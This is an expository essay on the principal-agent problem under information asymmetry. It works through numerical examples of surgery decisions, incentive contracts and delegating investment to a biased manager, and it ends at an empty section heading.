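# The principal-agent problem under information asymmetry: can an agent choose as a fully informed principal would?

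## What the problem is, and what a perfect agent would do

The principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, leaves a decision to another, the agent, who knows different things and may want different things. Shareholders leave the running of a company to its managers, patients leave much of their treatment to physicians, and voters leave lawmaking to the people they elect. In each case the principal lives with the result. The agent usually has time and expertise that the principal lacks, which is why the principal delegates the decision and also why the principal finds it hard to tell whether the agent has chosen well.

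An information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists have mostly studied how it affects pay and effort. A more basic question is when the agent picks the option that the principal would have picked if the principal had known everything relevant to the choice. A perfect agent would always pick that option.

Definitions of the agency relationship vary in breadth. Ross's *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) includes any case in which one party acts "for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another in some domain of decisions. Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) uses a narrower definition, a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and delegates some authority to decide. Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) has the broadest definition, requiring only that one person's action affect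 the welfare of both. Under that definition, a careless driver is the agent of whoever the car hits, which Arrow admitted was an odd use of language. The question of a perfect agent makes most sense when one person decides for another.

### Utility, hidden knowledge and the second best

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes a person prefers. It has to cover everything the person cares about, including the relief an operation brings, the pain, the bill and the weeks in bed. When outcomes are uncertain, economists calculate each option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They assume that people choose the option with the highest expected utility. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, credits Daniel Bernoulli with proposing this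 hypothesis in 1738, and defends it as plausible and easier to work with than any rival.

In 1984, Arrow named two kinds of things the principal cannot see, hidden action and hidden information. A hidden action is something the agent does out of the principal's sight, typically how hard the agent works. It matters only where luck also affects the outcome, since otherwise the principal could infer the action from the result. Hidden information is something the agent has observed and the principal has not, so the principal may watch everything the agent does and still be unable to judge it. A patient, for example, knows that the surgeon operated but may not know whether operating was the right decision. The older names, moral hazard and adverse selection respectively, come from insurance and are still common. CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, a textbook unit, adds that an action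 both parties can see causes the same trouble if a court cannot verify it, because no contract can then depend on it.

The first best is the best result attainable if everything were observable, and the second best is the best attainable when some things are hidden. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, illustrates the difference with a repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the two would agree on one unit of effort for a flat fee, and a weighted sum of their utilities would be 0.75. But the owner sees only how long the machine runs. A flat fee would give the repairman no reason to work, so the fee has to rise with the running time, which makes him bear some of the risk that the machine fails through bad luck. Under the best such contract, he puts in half a unit of effort, and the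 weighted sum drops to 0.5625. Holmstrom proves that, under the assumptions of his model, the second best is always strictly worse than the first.

### A gap on both sides

Even a well-organised society would have differences in knowledge. Arrow pointed out in 1963 that information takes resources to produce and pass on, so it collects among the people who can make most use of it. If every patient learned as much surgery as a surgeon, many years of training would be wasted. Ross made the related point that, for some questions, the whole reason for having an agent is that one party has better information about the world than the other, though he allowed that the better-informed party might be the principal.

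Information asymmetry can run both ways, and this matters more than the early models suggest. The principal nearly always knows their own preferences better than the agent does. A patient knows how much they dread a long recovery, who depends on their wages, and how badly they want to walk without pain, while the surgeon has to guess or ask. An agent who knows the facts about the options still needs the principal's preferences to rank them.

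Much of contract theory, the branch of economics that deals with the design of incentives, leaves out the problem of finding out what the principal wants. In Holmstrom's model, the principal cares only about wealth and prefers more of it. Ross's agent doesn't have to find out what the principal wants either. The principal offers a schedule of fees, and the agent maximises their own expected utility under it, so the principal's wishes affect the agent's choice only through the fee. This is reasonable for a factory owner, whose wishes nobody needs to investigate, but much less reasonable for a patient.

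### The benchmark

Let *s* stand for the relevant facts and *k* for the principal's preferences. Write U(a, s, k) for the principal's expected utility from option *a* when the facts are *s* and the preferences are *k*. The fully informed choice, F(s, k), is the option that makes this number as large as possible:

F(s, k) = the option *a* that maximises U(a, s, k).

A perfect agent chooses F(s, k) for every combination of *s* and *k*. An ordinary agent chooses some option *d*, which may differ from it. If C is whatever the parties spend on narrowing the difference, then

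agency loss = average of [ U(F(s, k), s, k) − U(d, s, k) ] + C,

with the average taken over all the facts and preferences that might obtain, and with C in the same units as utility.

This definition depends only on the agent's choices, so an agent with selfish motives can be perfect if those motives always lead to the right option. A perfect agent can still get bad outcomes, because knowing the facts does not include knowing the future. Ross's agent acts before the payoff is known, and a surgeon who correctly puts the odds of success at nine in ten will still see about one operation in ten fail. The definition also assumes that the principal has preferences definite enough to maximise, which some writers dispute.

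An agent can fail to choose as a fully informed principal would for several reasons, which call for different remedies. The agent may not know how the options will turn out. The agent may also not know the principal's preferences. Someone buying ice cream for a friend can see every flavour and has nothing to gain from a bad choice, but may still choose badly without knowing which flavour the friend likes. Interests may also conflict, which CORE Econ defines as a situation in which one party can gain more only if the other does less well. An agent in that position may know exactly what the principal would choose and still choose something else. Finally, fixing these problems can take time and money. Explanations take time, as does writing, understanding and enforcing a contract. A patient can pay for a second opinion, but the fee reduces the benefit of getting one.

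### One operation, worked through

Suppose an operation brings a patient relief worth 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is either 0.5 or 0.9, and only the surgeon knows which. Recovery is worth either −4 or −8 to the patient, whether or not the operation succeeds, and only the patient knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and declining the operation is worth 0.

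With a chance of 0.9 and a recovery cost of 4, operating is worth 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The other values follow in the same way.

| Chance of success | Recovery cost | Value of operating | Fully informed choice | Patient decides alone | Surgeon decides alone | Surgeon with a private gain of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 5 | operate | operate | operate | operate |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | operate | decline | operate | operate |
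| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | operate | operate | decline | operate |
| 0.5 | 8 | −3 | decline | decline | decline | operate |
| **Average value to the patient** | | | **1.75** | **1.5** | **1.5** | **1** |

The fully informed choice is to operate in every case but the last. Its average value is (5 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 1.75.

A patient deciding alone knows only the average chance of success, 0.7, and so expects relief of 7. If the burden of recovery is 4, the patient expects a net benefit of 3 and accepts the operation; if it is 8, the patient expects −1 and declines. The average net benefit is 1.5, which is 0.25 less than a perfect agent would achieve, because some patients who face a hard recovery turn down an operation that was very likely to work.

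Now suppose a surgeon decides, who cares only about the patient but does not know the burden of recovery and has to assume the average, 6. The operation then looks worth 3 when the chance of success is 0.9 and −1 when it is 0.5, so the surgeon operates only on patients with the higher chance. The average is again 1.5, but different patients lose. They are the ones who would have recovered easily and would gladly have accepted an even chance of success. Someone who knew neither number would expect a relief of 7 and a burden of 6, and would always operate, for an average of 1.

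With these numbers, missing facts and missing preferences happen to cause exactly the same loss. In general, handing the decision to the better-trained party replaces ignorance of the facts with ignorance of the principal's preferences, which doesn't necessarily improve the decision.

Now suppose the surgeon also gains 1.5 from operating, perhaps through a fee, and weighs this equally with the patient's welfare. Operating on a patient with poor prospects, which looked worth −1, now looks worth 0.5 to the surgeon, who therefore operates on everybody. The value to the patient falls from 1.5 to 1, the same as for a decision made with neither piece of information, because the surgeon still knows the odds but no longer acts on them. A patient who foresaw this would do better to decide alone.

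The total loss of 0.75 can't be divided into 0.25 for missing preferences and 0.5 for the conflict of interest, because telling the surgeon the recovery cost eliminates all of it, even though the private gain stays the same. In the last row of the table, the only one in which operating is a mistake, the informed surgeon values the operation at −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 and declines. In the other three rows the surgeon correctly operates, and so chooses as a perfect agent would. A surgeon who doesn't know the recovery cost starts to do harm once the private gain passes 1, while one who knows it makes no wrong choices with any gain up to 3. The loss from a conflict of interest therefore depends on how much the agent knows about the principal, and measuring either in isolation can mislead.

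The conversation is worth having only if it benefits the patient by more than the cost of repair, which is what the conversation itself takes from the patient. If the surgeon has no private gain, learning the recovery cost raises the patient's average from 1.5 to 1.75. With a cost of repair equivalent to 0.1, the conversation is worth having and the agency loss is 0.1. With a cost of 0.4, the patient would end up with 1.35, so the second best is for the surgeon to guess and the patient to accept 1.5. If the surgeon is self-interested, the same conversation is worth 0.75 to the patient, so it is worth having even when the cost of repair is 0.4.

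Someone who knew in advance whether each operation would succeed could average 2.8, more than any of these. But neither party has that knowledge, so the fair standard for an agent remains 1.75.

### Where the idea came from

Jensen and Meckling open with a passage from Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that company directors, managing other people's money, could not be expected to watch over it as partners watch over their own. The modern treatment of the medical case begins with a 1963 paper by Arrow. Savedoff, writing at the World Health Organization four decades later, judged that it marked the creation of health economics as a discipline. Arrow argued that physicians necessarily know much more than patients about what treatment can do, and that both sides know this, which affects how they deal with each other. He added in a footnote that the belief is what matters for economics, since physicians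 may once have known little more than their patients. Patients cannot learn by trial and error either, because severe illness is rare in any one life. Insurance that paid out whenever treatment failed would make the gap in knowledge harmless. Without it, the patient must delegate "much of his freedom of choice", and Arrow read licensing, professional ethics and the distaste for profit in medicine as substitutes for that insurance. He also noted that a physician who wants to avoid any suspicion of not being a "true agent" is safest giving the standard best treatment of the day, even when another would save the patient money.

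Ross turned the relationship into a general mathematical problem ten years later. Principal and agent each have a utility function, the agent's act and chance together produce a payoff, and a fee schedule divides it. Ross identified a condition under which the agent "will always choose the act that the principal most desires". The fee has to split every payoff so that the principal's utility from what remains is an increasing linear function of the agent's utility from the fee. The two then rank all gambles identically. Only a limited class of utility functions allows such a fee to share risk efficiently as well, and in that class the fee is a fixed share of the payoff plus a constant. The formal theory therefore had a kind of perfect agent early on, but Ross assumed that both parties hold the same beliefs about the world. He acknowledged that this set aside what may be the main reason for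 hiring an agent, so his result shows that a contract can align attitudes to risk, but not that it can make up for a gap in knowledge. Jensen and Meckling, who added up what principals and agents spend on keeping the agent in line and the loss that remains, thought it "generally impossible" to ensure optimal decisions for the principal at zero cost.

### Four answers

Contract theorists take the agent's self-interest as given and try to narrow the gap with pay and monitoring. In the example, they would focus on the surgeon's 1.5. Their premise, as Carroll (2021) puts it in *Contract Theory*, is that if all parties were perfectly informed, there would essentially be no incentive problems to solve. Delegation theorists study principals who cannot fine-tune the agent's pay and instead let the agent decide within limits set in advance. Health economists have been more concerned with the 4 and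 the 8. They ask whether the physician can learn enough about the patient to choose as the patient would, or whether it is better to inform the patient and let them choose. Decision theorists leave contracts aside and ask when a principal should defer to an agent, given what the principal expects the agent to know and to do with that knowledge.

These answers conflict on several points, some of principle and some of fact. People disagree about which benefits and harms the agent should count, and in particular whether to include harms to others. They also disagree about how well agents know what their principals want, and about whether closing the gap is worth the resources it takes. We don't yet know whether principals make different decisions once they receive the missing information, but experiments can test this. If most of them choose what the agent would have chosen, the loss was small.

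## First view: contracts and monitoring narrow the gap

The central claim of contract theory is that an agent can choose well for a principal without sharing the principal's aims, provided that pay and monitoring make the right choice the most rewarding one. In the operation example, the surgeon's private gain cut the patient's average benefit from 1.5 to 1. If that gain is a fee for each operation, the hospital can pay a fixed salary instead, which returns the average to 1.5. It goes no higher because the surgeon still doesn't know how hard the patient would find the recovery.

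That surgeon already cared about the patient. Contract theorists usually study a harder case, an agent who cares only about their own income and effort, and work out how close the principal can get to the first best.

### Monitoring, bonding and residual loss

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of having an agent into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to keep the agent's decisions in line, through inspection, budget limits, pay policies and operating rules. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to reassure the principal, by guaranteeing not to take certain harmful actions or by arranging compensation for them. For example, managers may hire independent auditors to vouch for their accounts. Residual loss is the money value of the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal.

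The sum of the three corresponds to the agency loss defined earlier, where C is the spending on monitoring and bonding. A sensible principal stops monitoring when another dollar spent on it would prevent less than a dollar of harm, so some residual loss nearly always remains. A firm with outside shareholders is therefore worth less than if its manager owned all of it, but Jensen and Meckling call this failure to maximise value "perfectly consistent with efficiency". They also observe that agency costs arise in any joint effort, such as co-authoring a paper.

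### Hidden effort

Holmstrom's 1979 model, the source of the repairman example, shows what a contract can do about effort that the principal doesn't see. The principal first offers a schedule that sets a fee s(x) for every possible output *x*. The agent accepts or refuses and, after accepting, chooses an effort *a* at a personal cost V(a). Luck then affects the result, both parties see the output, and the principal pays the fee. Write U for the agent's utility from money. The principal looks for the schedule that gives the principal the highest expected utility, subject to two constraints:

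participation: the average of U(s(x)) − V(a) is at least what the agent could get elsewhere;

incentive: *a* is the effort that makes the average of U(s(x)) − V(a) as large as possible.

Because of the participation constraint, the principal has to compensate the agent for both effort and risk. The incentive constraint applies because the principal can't observe the agent's effort, and the agent will work only as hard as the pay schedule makes worthwhile. A principal who could observe effort could drop the incentive constraint and reach the first best.

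Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel Prize lecture, gives the solution for a simple case in which the agent chooses between high and low effort and the principal is indifferent to risk and wants high effort:

1 / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ [1 − L(x)/H(x)].

Here H(x) and L(x) are the probabilities of output *x* under high and low effort, U′ is the extra utility the agent gets from a little more money, and λ and μ are positive numbers that depend on the two constraints. Extra money matters less to someone who is well paid, so the left side rises with the fee. When an output is equally likely under both levels of effort, the bracket is zero and the agent gets a basic fee. The agent earns a bonus for an output that is more likely under high effort and takes a deduction for one that is more likely under low effort, and these adjustments are larger when the output is stronger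 evidence of the agent's effort level.

Holmström found it surprising that the fee must vary as if output were evidence of the agent's effort. A principal who has designed the contract properly already knows that the agent will work hard, and so has nothing to infer from the output. But if the fee did not vary this way, the agent would have no reason to work. Because the fee depends on what output suggests about effort, pay need not always rise with output. If a business has good and bad times, a fairly high output may suggest that the agent slacked in good times, while a lower one may suggest that the agent worked hard in bad times.

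### What is worth observing

The same reasoning settles what other information belongs in the contract. Holmstrom proved that a signal observed alongside output allows a contract that is better for both parties if, and only if, it is informative about the agent's action. A signal *y* is uninformative when the joint probability of *x* and *y* splits into one factor that doesn't depend on effort and another that doesn't depend on *y*:

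f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a).

In that case output alone reveals as much about effort as output and *y* together, so making pay depend on *y* would add risk for no benefit. Any other signal is worth using if it is free, even a very noisy one, because the principal can give it so little weight that the extra risk is negligible compared with the improvement in incentives.

Suppose the repairman's machine can also fail because of a component he doesn't control. An owner who can tell which part failed should pay him more for the same running time if it was that component. Similarly, if good locks affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglars take, the break-in is the insurer's only evidence about the householder's precautions. The householder should then pay a fixed amount towards any claim and the insurer should cover the rest. The result also favours judging managers against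 others in their industry, since the performance of other firms shows how much was luck. But Holmström adds that fully removing the oil price from an oil executive's pay would distort investment, which ought to respond to that price.

This is encouraging for someone who hires an expert. A patient can't follow an operation, but a colleague's review, a complication rate or a nurse's report can provide evidence of what the surgeon did. Holmstrom shows that the principal doesn't have to collect such evidence every time, since investigating only after bad outcomes, or at random, still yields an informative signal. However, his theorem doesn't show how much a signal is worth, and some cost more to collect than they bring in.

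### A linear contract, worked through

A simpler contract, with a salary and a fixed share of output, makes it possible to put numbers on the loss. Let output be *q* = *a* + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *v*. Effort costs the agent *c* times *a* squared over 2, so each further unit of effort is harder than the last. The agent receives a salary *S* plus a share *b* of output. Georgiadis, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on linear contracts, assumes that the agent dislikes risk to a constant degree *r*, which means that the agent values an uncertain income at its average minus *r*/2 times its variance. The whole arrangement is then worth this much to the agent:

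S + ba − ca²/2 − rb²v/2.

One more unit of effort brings the agent *b* and costs *ca*, so the agent stops at *a* = *b*/*c*. The principal, who is indifferent to risk, keeps (1 − b)a − S. Adding the two values together gives the total surplus:

a − ca²/2 − rb²v/2.

The salary drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. Substituting *b*/*c* for *a* turns this into

b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²v/2.

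A slightly larger share raises the surplus as long as 1/c − b/c − rbv is positive, and the surplus peaks where this expression reaches zero:

b = 1/(1 + rcv).

The best share is smaller when the agent is more averse to risk, when output is a noisier measure of effort, and when effort becomes harder more quickly. If the principal could observe effort, the two would agree on effort *a* = 1/*c* in return for a flat wage, and the surplus would be 1/(2*c*).

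Take *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and *v* = 0.5. The best share is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Effort | Output minus cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, effort hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of output | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All of output | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Flat wage, effort observable | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Hidden effort therefore halves the surplus, from 0.5 to 0.25. Half of the loss comes from the agent working less and half from the risk the agent bears. Giving the agent the whole output restores full effort, but the cost of risk then cancels the surplus from that effort.

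The principal bears the whole loss. If the agent's alternative is worth nothing, the principal does best with these numbers by paying no salary, because the agent's expected commission of 0.25 is just enough to compensate for the effort (0.125) and the risk (0.125). The principal keeps 0.25, compared with 0.5 if effort were observable.

In the same example, suppose monitoring cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.125. The best share would rise to 0.8 and the surplus to 0.4, so the principal should be willing to pay up to 0.15 for the monitoring. If it cost 0.05, the agency loss would fall from 0.25 to 0.15, made up of the 0.05 spent on monitoring and a remaining shortfall of 0.1.

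### Why linear

A linear contract isn't the best contract under these assumptions. James Mirrlees, whose work in the 1970s preceded Holmström's, showed that a principal can come as close as desired to the first best by paying a flat wage unless output is extremely low, and punishing the agent severely if it is. With normally distributed noise, extremely low output is overwhelming evidence of slacking, so an agent who works properly is almost never punished. But the scheme works only if punishments can be unlimited and the principal knows exactly how the noise is distributed. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, though he took it seriously enough to look for what the model was missing.

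His answer was that real agents adjust as they go. A salesperson with a monthly target can delay sales to count towards next month's bonus if, by the last week, they have already passed the target or have no hope of reaching it. A fixed commission gives no reason to do this because every sale earns the same amount. Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that linear pay is optimal in a model where the agent sees results come in and chooses effort again each period.

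Carroll offers a different justification, which better suits hiring an expert. In his model, the principal knows only some of the agent's options. Suppose the agent gets half the output and has one known option, which yields an average output of 1 at a cost of 0.25, leaving the agent 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The agent will switch to an unknown option only if it leaves him at least 0.25, so his half of the output must average at least that much. The principal's half is then also worth at least 0.25, whatever else the agent can do. Carroll proves that no contract offers a better guarantee than the best linear one, assuming that the agent is indifferent to risk and can't end up owing the principal money. Although the guarantee may be far below what a perfect agent would deliver, the principal can get it without knowing all the agent's options.

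### When the first best is within reach

If the principal can observe the agent's action and prove it in court, a contract that pays a fixed wage only if the agent takes the agreed action achieves the first best. The same contract works when luck doesn't affect output, because output then reveals effort. It can also work when slacking sometimes produces results that proper work never does, because the principal can punish those results severely without frightening careful agents. A surgical instrument left inside a patient is close to such a result.

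If the agent is indifferent to risk (*r* = 0), the best share in the formula is 1, and the agent chooses the first-best effort. The principal takes a payment of 0.5 in advance, and the agent keeps whatever the work brings in. Carroll notes that economists sometimes call this "selling the firm to the agent". It is the strongest form of the case for contracts because it deals with much more than effort. An agent who owns all the consequences will use everything they know to choose the most valuable option, so the principal doesn't need to understand the decision. The agent then chooses as a perfect agent would, as long as the principal's stake has a money value that the agent can take over.

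A contract that charges the agent for failure also works only if the agent can afford the charge. Laffont and Martimort (2001) analyze what happens otherwise in their textbook, *The Theory of Incentives I*. To put numbers on their formulas, suppose that working hard costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75. If the agent can bear a loss, the principal can pay 2 for success and charge 2 for failure. Hard work then raises the agent's expected pay from 0 to 1, which just covers its cost. If the agent has no money to lose, the principal can't charge for failure and has to pay 4 for success to give the same incentive. An agent who works hard now expects to be paid 3 for work that costs 1. With a wealthy agent, the principal would want hard work whenever success was worth at least 4 more than failure. With an agent who has no money, success has to be worth at least 12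 more. When the difference is between 4 and 12, the principal doesn't pay for hard work, even though its benefit would exceed its cost.

### Why the clients of experts seldom get there

People who hire experts rarely meet any of these conditions. They often can't judge the action even when they see it. Laffont and Martimort quote Arrow's 1968 remark that an agent "has been selected for his specialized knowledge", and that the principal therefore can't hope to check the agent's performance completely. A client who can't tell which action was right can't use a contract that pays a fixed wage for taking it.

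The outcome is a poor substitute when it depends heavily on luck. If the variance in the linear example were 4.5 instead of 0.5, the best share would be 0.1 and the surplus 0.05, a tenth of the first best. Other outcomes arrive too late. A client may not know for thirty years whether a pension adviser's recommendation was sound. Holmström's analysis supports tying pay to delayed information, and he thinks firms in the 1990s let executives cash in their share options too quickly. But an individual client can hardly hold back an adviser's fee for decades. Both sides can also see some outcomes that no court can verify, such as how much pain a patient is in.

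Selling the stake is usually impossible as well. A patient can't transfer a painful recovery to the surgeon. The surgeon could promise money instead, but would then need to know how bad the recovery is for this patient, who would have reason to exaggerate. In the operation example, that is the difference between 4 and 8, which the surgeon didn't know. The basic model leaves this difficulty out because Holmström assumes that the parties know each other's utility functions when they sign the contract.

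Employers seem to have reached a similar view of strong incentives. Holmström notes that firms use performance pay sparingly and that most employees are on fixed pay, partly because rewarding the measurable parts of a job draws effort away from the rest. His own views changed too. In his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate, he had to collect factory data for a planning model meant to help top management allocate investment funds. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get them the money they thought they deserved. He proposed charging the factories a market-like price for funds, which he now considers a failure. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives internally.

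### Reputation, liability and professional duty

Defenders of the contractual view can reply that the written contract is only part of what restrains an agent. Holmstrom pointed out in 1979 that when the same situation repeats, luck tends to even out and bad conduct becomes easier to detect. Suppose a careful surgeon succeeds in 90% of operations and a careless one in 80%. A failed operation is twice as likely with the careless surgeon, but one failure is weak evidence of carelessness. Over 100 operations, the careful surgeon will average 90 successes and the careless one 80, with a typical variation of 3 or 4 either way, so their records will usually be enough to tell them apart.

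This helps whoever sees the whole record, such as a hospital or an insurer. It does much less for a patient who has one serious operation in a lifetime, unless someone publishes the figures. Surgeons can also improve their figures by turning away difficult cases. An agent with a reputation to build works for the people who can advance it, and the principal may not be one of them. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Bengt Holmstrom and the black box of the firm*, an article about his work, gives the example of a surgeon who spends the hospital's money on things that matter mainly to a career elsewhere. Reputation can restrain principals too. Holmstrom notes that firms reward employees based on information that never appears in a contract, and keep such unwritten promises because they care about their standing in the labour market.

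Liability can work even for a one-off client. Suppose the earlier surgeon, who has a private gain of 1.5 and doesn't know the recovery cost, must pay a penalty of 2 for every operation that fails. The expected penalty is 1 when the chance of success is 0.5 and 0.2 when it is 0.9. Operating on a patient with poor prospects looked worth 0.5 to the surgeon and now looks worth −0.5, while operating on one with good prospects still looks worth 4.3. The surgeon therefore operates only when the prospects are good, and the patient's average, not counting the penalties, returns from 1 to 1.5. The rule works without anyone else knowing the odds, because the expected penalty is highest for the operations the surgeon knows to be risky.

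But this works only if a court can establish that the operation failed and the surgeon can pay. When courts look for negligence instead of failure, they need other experts to say what the agent should have done. Agents then have a reason to follow accepted practice even when something else would suit the client better, as Arrow noted of physicians. Holmstrom observes that even a very small chance of inspection will produce the right action if the inspection is accurate and the punishment can be severe enough. However, an agent's wealth limits the penalty, and liability insurance weakens its effect further by passing part of it to someone else.

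Professional duty affects even conduct that nobody can observe. In the linear example, an agent on a flat wage who put in an effort of 0.5 out of conscience would produce a surplus of 0.375. The commission produces the same effort but a surplus of only 0.25, because it makes the agent carry risk. Holmstrom mentions an extreme case in which effort causes the agent no disutility up to a certain level, which the agent can't exceed. A flat fee then achieves the first best. Laffont and Martimort accept that norms have a large role in social behaviour, and suggest that the next step for research may be to study how norms and private incentives interact.

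Principals can't easily tell which agents are conscientious, as when a patient chooses between two surgeons. Conscience also doesn't supply missing knowledge, so a conscientious surgeon on a salary still averages only 1.5 in the operation example. To reach 1.75, the surgeon must find out how the patient feels about recovery, and a contract that pays an expert to become informed has its own costs.

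## Second view: let the expert decide within limits

Delegation theorists study cases where no contract can tie pay to results. A principal who needs an expert's knowledge can then either ask for advice and decide, or let the expert decide. Letting the expert decide is often better, even when the principal knows that the expert wants something different, and limiting the expert's options often improves the result further.

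*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm expanding into a new market. Headquarters controls the money, but only the local manager knows how much investment the market justifies, and the manager would like to run a bigger business. Suppose the right investment for headquarters is *s*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager prefers *s* + *b*, where the bias *b* is the distance between what the two would choose given the same facts. If the firm invests *a*, headquarters loses (a − s)² and the manager loses (a − s − b)². A perfect agent would always invest *s*, and headquarters would lose nothing, so the expected loss of headquarters is the agency loss.

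Without any information, headquarters does best to invest 0.5. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or 0.0833.

### Why advice becomes coarse

Suppose the bias is 0.1 and headquarters believes whatever figure the manager reports. A manager who knows that the right investment is 0.5 will report 0.6. If headquarters expects this and subtracts 0.1, the manager will report 0.7. No exact figure can be credible, because the manager always gains by inflating it a little more than headquarters expects.

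Vague advice can still be credible. The standard analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which proves that a biased expert reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the facts lie in. Take two messages, "low" and "high", with the boundary between them at *m*. On hearing "low", headquarters invests the average of the lower interval, *m*/2. On hearing "high", it invests (1 + m)/2. The manager will use the messages honestly only if, when *s* is exactly *m*, both investments are equally attractive. The manager's preferred investment, m + b, must then lie halfway between them:

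m + b = (1 + 2m)/4, so m = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. Headquarters invests either 0.15 or 0.65, and a manager at the boundary wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. The facts fall in an interval of width *w* with probability *w*, and the average squared error within it is w²/12. The expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12 = 0.0308, almost two thirds less than if headquarters decided without advice.

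The "high" message covers a range more than twice as wide as "low" because a manager who wants to expand is tempted to send it. With more messages, each interval would have to be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, here 0.4. Three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, so this bias allows at most two. A bias of 0.05 leaves room for three. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, the principal gains from more similar preferences when both sides use the finest credible set of intervals. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the boundary between "low" and "high" falls to zero and advice of this kind carries no information.

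These results concern claims that the principal can't check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this setting with models in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie. If the manager could prove the level of demand, a manager with excellent figures would show them. Headquarters would then take silence to mean that demand was less than excellent, so managers with good figures would have a reason to show theirs, and so on down. Delegation is therefore most needed when the principal can't verify the expert's evidence. *Noisy talk* finds that, with squared-error loss and a uniform distribution, a small chance that a message goes astray can also raise welfare for almost every level of bias.

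### Handing over the decision

A manager with a bias of 0.1 who is free to choose always invests 0.1 too much. The loss is 0.1² = 0.01, less than a third of the loss when headquarters decides after hearing the manager's advice. Headquarters gets the average investment right, but it has to treat very different markets alike, while the manager responds fully to the facts of each market.

With the boundary at 1/2 − 2b, two-message advice gives a loss of b² + 1/48, compared with b² for full delegation. Delegation is therefore better at any bias for which the two messages carry information, and it is also better than finer advice.

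A cap improves on full delegation. The manager would sometimes invest as much as 1.1, although no market justifies more than 1. If headquarters sets a cap at *c*, the manager reaches it whenever *s* is above c − b. The cap should therefore equal the average right investment in those cases:

c = (c − b + 1)/2, so c = 1 − b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9. The cap makes no difference in 80% of cases, where the loss stays at 0.01. In the other 20%, the investment is held at 0.9, which is right on average, and the average loss is 0.2²/12 = 0.0033. The overall loss is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.0033 = 0.0087.

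| Who decides | Expected loss, bias 0.1 | Expected loss, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters, uninformed | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Headquarters, after advice | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
| Manager, no limit | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Manager, capped at 1 − *b* | 0.0087 | 0.054 |

With a bias of 0.3, advice is worthless and full delegation is worse than guessing, but the manager is still useful if headquarters caps investment at 0.7. The manager invests up to the cap in the 60% of cases where demand is strongest, so headquarters in effect chooses the investment in those cases and relies on the manager to scale it down when demand is weaker. With a bias of 0.5, the cap would be 0.5 and the manager would always choose it, so headquarters would in effect make every decision itself.

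### Choosing the limits

Holmström, whose analysis of hidden effort came up earlier, posed the general problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*, published in 1984. The principal chooses a set D of permitted options, and the agent observes the facts and takes whichever permitted option the agent likes best. As the survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) formulates it, the principal looks for the D that maximises

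the average of U(y(s), s), where y(s) is the option in D that the agent prefers when the facts are *s*.

The principal only has to check whether the agent's choice was in D, not whether the agent told the truth or chose well. Even a principal who understands nothing about the subject can usually check this.

Holmström considered sets that form a single interval, such as "any amount up to 0.9". Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, dropped that restriction and found that an interval is still best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. With squared-error loss and a constant bias, as He and colleagues recount, an interval is optimal even compared with schemes that use lotteries, if the distribution of the facts meets a regularity condition. The uniform distribution in the example meets it, so no arrangement without payments beats the cap of 0.9. *Optimal Delegation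 in a Multidimensional World* (2022) notes that economists have used such results to explain spending caps for managers, price ceilings set by regulators, and maximum tariffs in trade agreements.

Intervals work only because the manager wants to invest less when demand is weaker. A manager who wanted the largest possible budget regardless of demand would take the top of any interval, and headquarters would learn nothing. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) makes this point about agents whose preferences over decisions don't depend on the facts.

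Linking several decisions can make delegation worthwhile even when the bias is large. Suppose the manager runs two markets with unrelated levels of demand, wants to overinvest equally in both, and must spend a total of exactly 1. Giving one market more means giving the other less, so the manager divides the money according to the difference in demand, as headquarters would. The remaining loss comes from fixing the total. It is 0.0417 per market at every level of bias, half the loss from deciding uninformed. Separate caps are much better than the fixed budget when the bias is 0.1, but worse when it is 0.3, where they lose 0.054 per market. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* proves that linking decisions stays valuable however large the bias, although a manager who preferred one market to the other would distort how this simple budget is divided.

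A principal can also limit an agent by making some choices a nuisance. In *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives*, Ambrus and Egorov (2009) consider a principal who requires paperwork for certain choices. The best arrangement can include this paperwork even though it is pure waste in their model and also hurts the principal, who must still make the job worth accepting for the agent.

### Delegation or communication

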